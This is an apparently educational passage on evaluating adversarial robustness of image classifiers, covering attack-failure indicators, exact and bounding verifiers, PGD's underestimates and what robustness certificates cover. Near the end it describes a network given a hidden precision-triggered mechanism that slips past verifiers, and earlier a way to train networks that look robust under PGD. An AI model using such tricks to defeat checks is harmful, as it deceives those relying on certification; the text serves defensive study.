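Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences would pass every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 would fail at least one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticised researchers for treating the five warning signs of Athalye and colleagues as conclusive in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). They argue that the signs miss some kinds of masking, particularly in defences that inject random noise.

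### Automatic alarms

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned such checks into six measurements that software can make during or after an attack.

| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the computation fails | approximate the component with BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more on average at tiny distances | average the gradients |
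| Silent success | the attack found an error but returned a later image that wasn't one | return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement | take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the example fools the substitute but not the target | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even without a limit on ε | change the loss |

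The researchers applied these indicators to seven defences whose original tests were known or suspected to be weak, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator was triggered for every defence. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original tests and 9% or less under the corrected attacks. No indicator was triggered for two control models, an undefended one with 0% accuracy under PGD and an adversarially trained one with 48%.

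The defence that kept 9% accuracy was k-winners-take-all, and two warnings remained after the corrections. The warnings were justified, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence to 0.16%.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six well-regarded robust models with APGD, and the unconstrained-failure indicator flagged all of them. They conclude that the published evaluations of these models are unreliable. This is weaker evidence than the seven corrections, because they used only ten images per model for this indicator and did not produce a stronger attack. An attack can also get stuck far from the original image without having missed any adversarial example within 8/255.

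An attack that triggers none of the six indicators doesn't prove that a model is robust either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

### How a verifier proves robustness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget causes an error. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents an exact verifier, which, given enough time, can determine for every image whether any perturbation within the budget causes an error. The verifier turns the attacker's problem into a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

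The method relies on the fact that a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Suppose that a ReLU's input z can range from −1 to 3 within the perturbation budget. The verifier describes its output y with a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge z,\qquad y \le 3a,\qquad y \le z + 1 - a$$

These constraints force y to be 0 if a = 0 and to equal z if a = 1. The verifier writes similar constraints for the whole network and adds the condition that some wrong class has a higher logit than the true one. A solver then looks for an allowed image that satisfies all of these constraints. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the original image has a certificate of robustness.

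In the worst case, the solver has to try every combination of switches. Tjeng and colleagues avoid most of this work by first calculating the range of each ReLU's input, because a ReLU whose input can't change sign within the budget needs no switch. One of their MNIST networks had 4,804 ReLUs, but at ε = 0.1 only 121 per image needed a switch on average. That still leaves about 10³⁶ combinations, but the solver decided more than 95% of the images without branching on any switch.

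A bounding verifier is faster but can leave images undecided. One approach lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve. In the example above, an input of z = 0 could then produce any output from 0 to 0.75, although the real ReLU produces only 0. The verifier therefore checks every output the network can produce and some that it can't. If none of them is an error, the image is certified. If some are, the image is left undecided, because the real network might not make those errors.

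Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each unit, is quicker still. Suppose a pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6, two units copy it, and the true class's lead is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The lead is always 0.1 because the two units are always equal. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so it calculates a range from −0.1 to 0.3 and fails to certify a robust image.

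### What PGD missed on small networks

An exact verifier gives testers the correct answer, which no benchmark of attacks can do. Tjeng and colleagues compared one with PGD, run from a single random start, on four versions of a small MNIST network, each trained for provable robustness at a different ε. The last column includes only digits that the network classified correctly before the attack but that had an adversarial example within the budget.

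| ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Best earlier proven bound | Vulnerable digits that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 43% |

PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and by nearly 10 at ε = 0.4. The bounding verifiers underestimated it, with larger errors than PGD's at every ε.

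Most of the digits PGD missed had their nearest adversarial example almost ε away. When the smallest successful perturbation nearly fills the budget, adversarial examples probably occupy only a small part of the allowed region, and few random starts will lead there. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the budget, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD.

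The figures show that PGD can miss a large share of the vulnerable images even when nobody has deliberately tried to mask gradients. More restarts would probably have narrowed the gap. The networks were also small and trained in an unusual way, so we can't use the figures to estimate how far PGD falls short on a modern model.

Networks trained with PGD are harder to verify. With the same architecture and ε = 0.1, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per digit on the network trained for provability and 136 seconds on the one trained with PGD. It also ran out of time on some digits for the PGD-trained network, so it could only place that network's robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. The PGD attack had given an estimate of 95.90%.

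### How far verification reaches now

Tjeng and colleagues' largest network was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. They showed that its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was between 22.4% and 22.7%. Its accuracy on clean images was only 27%, because training for provability had lowered it so much.

Proven robust accuracy remains far below robust accuracy measured under attack. The best proven CIFAR-10 result in Tramèr's 2021 comparison was 33% at 8/255, while RobustBench's current leader has 75.28% under AutoAttack. These are different models, so the 42-point gap doesn't measure AutoAttack's error. The leader is far larger than the networks in these verification studies, and a proof might confirm most of its 75.28% or much less.

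Because exact verification is NP-hard, there is still a choice between approximate bounds and much more computation (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). Newer methods have improved the approximate bounds, and *SDP-CROWN* (2025) considerably narrowed the gap between proven bounds and PGD results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 limits. But the paper notes that bounds of this general type must become loose once perturbations are large enough.

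*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) tests a verifier for graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and links. The share of nodes it certified fell sharply as ε grew, from 54.5% at ε = 0.02 to 2.2% at 0.05 and none at 0.1. The verifier took 5.1 seconds at ε = 0.01 and 72.7 seconds at 0.1. The uncertified nodes may still be robust, since a larger ε makes the proof harder as well as the attack stronger.

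### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to its stated norm and budget. For example, a certificate for an MNIST digit at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ covers changing all 784 pixels by 0.1, which has an ℓ2 length of 2.8. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 is outside the certificate, even though that change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.5. The certificate also does not cover shifting the digit sideways or rotating it.

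Robustness to one kind of change is often a poor predictor of robustness to others. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Even models that did better on average had worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

Carlini and colleagues add that a certificate covers only the images the verifier checked. Proving that 95% of the test digits are robust doesn't prove anything about the next digit someone writes, although it is good statistical evidence if that digit resembles the test set.

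The proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually model ideal arithmetic, but computers round their results in ways that depend on the hardware and software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploited this by giving an MNIST network a hidden mechanism that responds to numerical precision. One altered network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper found that leading verifiers did not cover all the ways such networks could behave once deployed. An ordinary network is very unlikely to fail so completely by accident, but a user who receives a certified network from someone else can't rule out tampering from the certificate alone.
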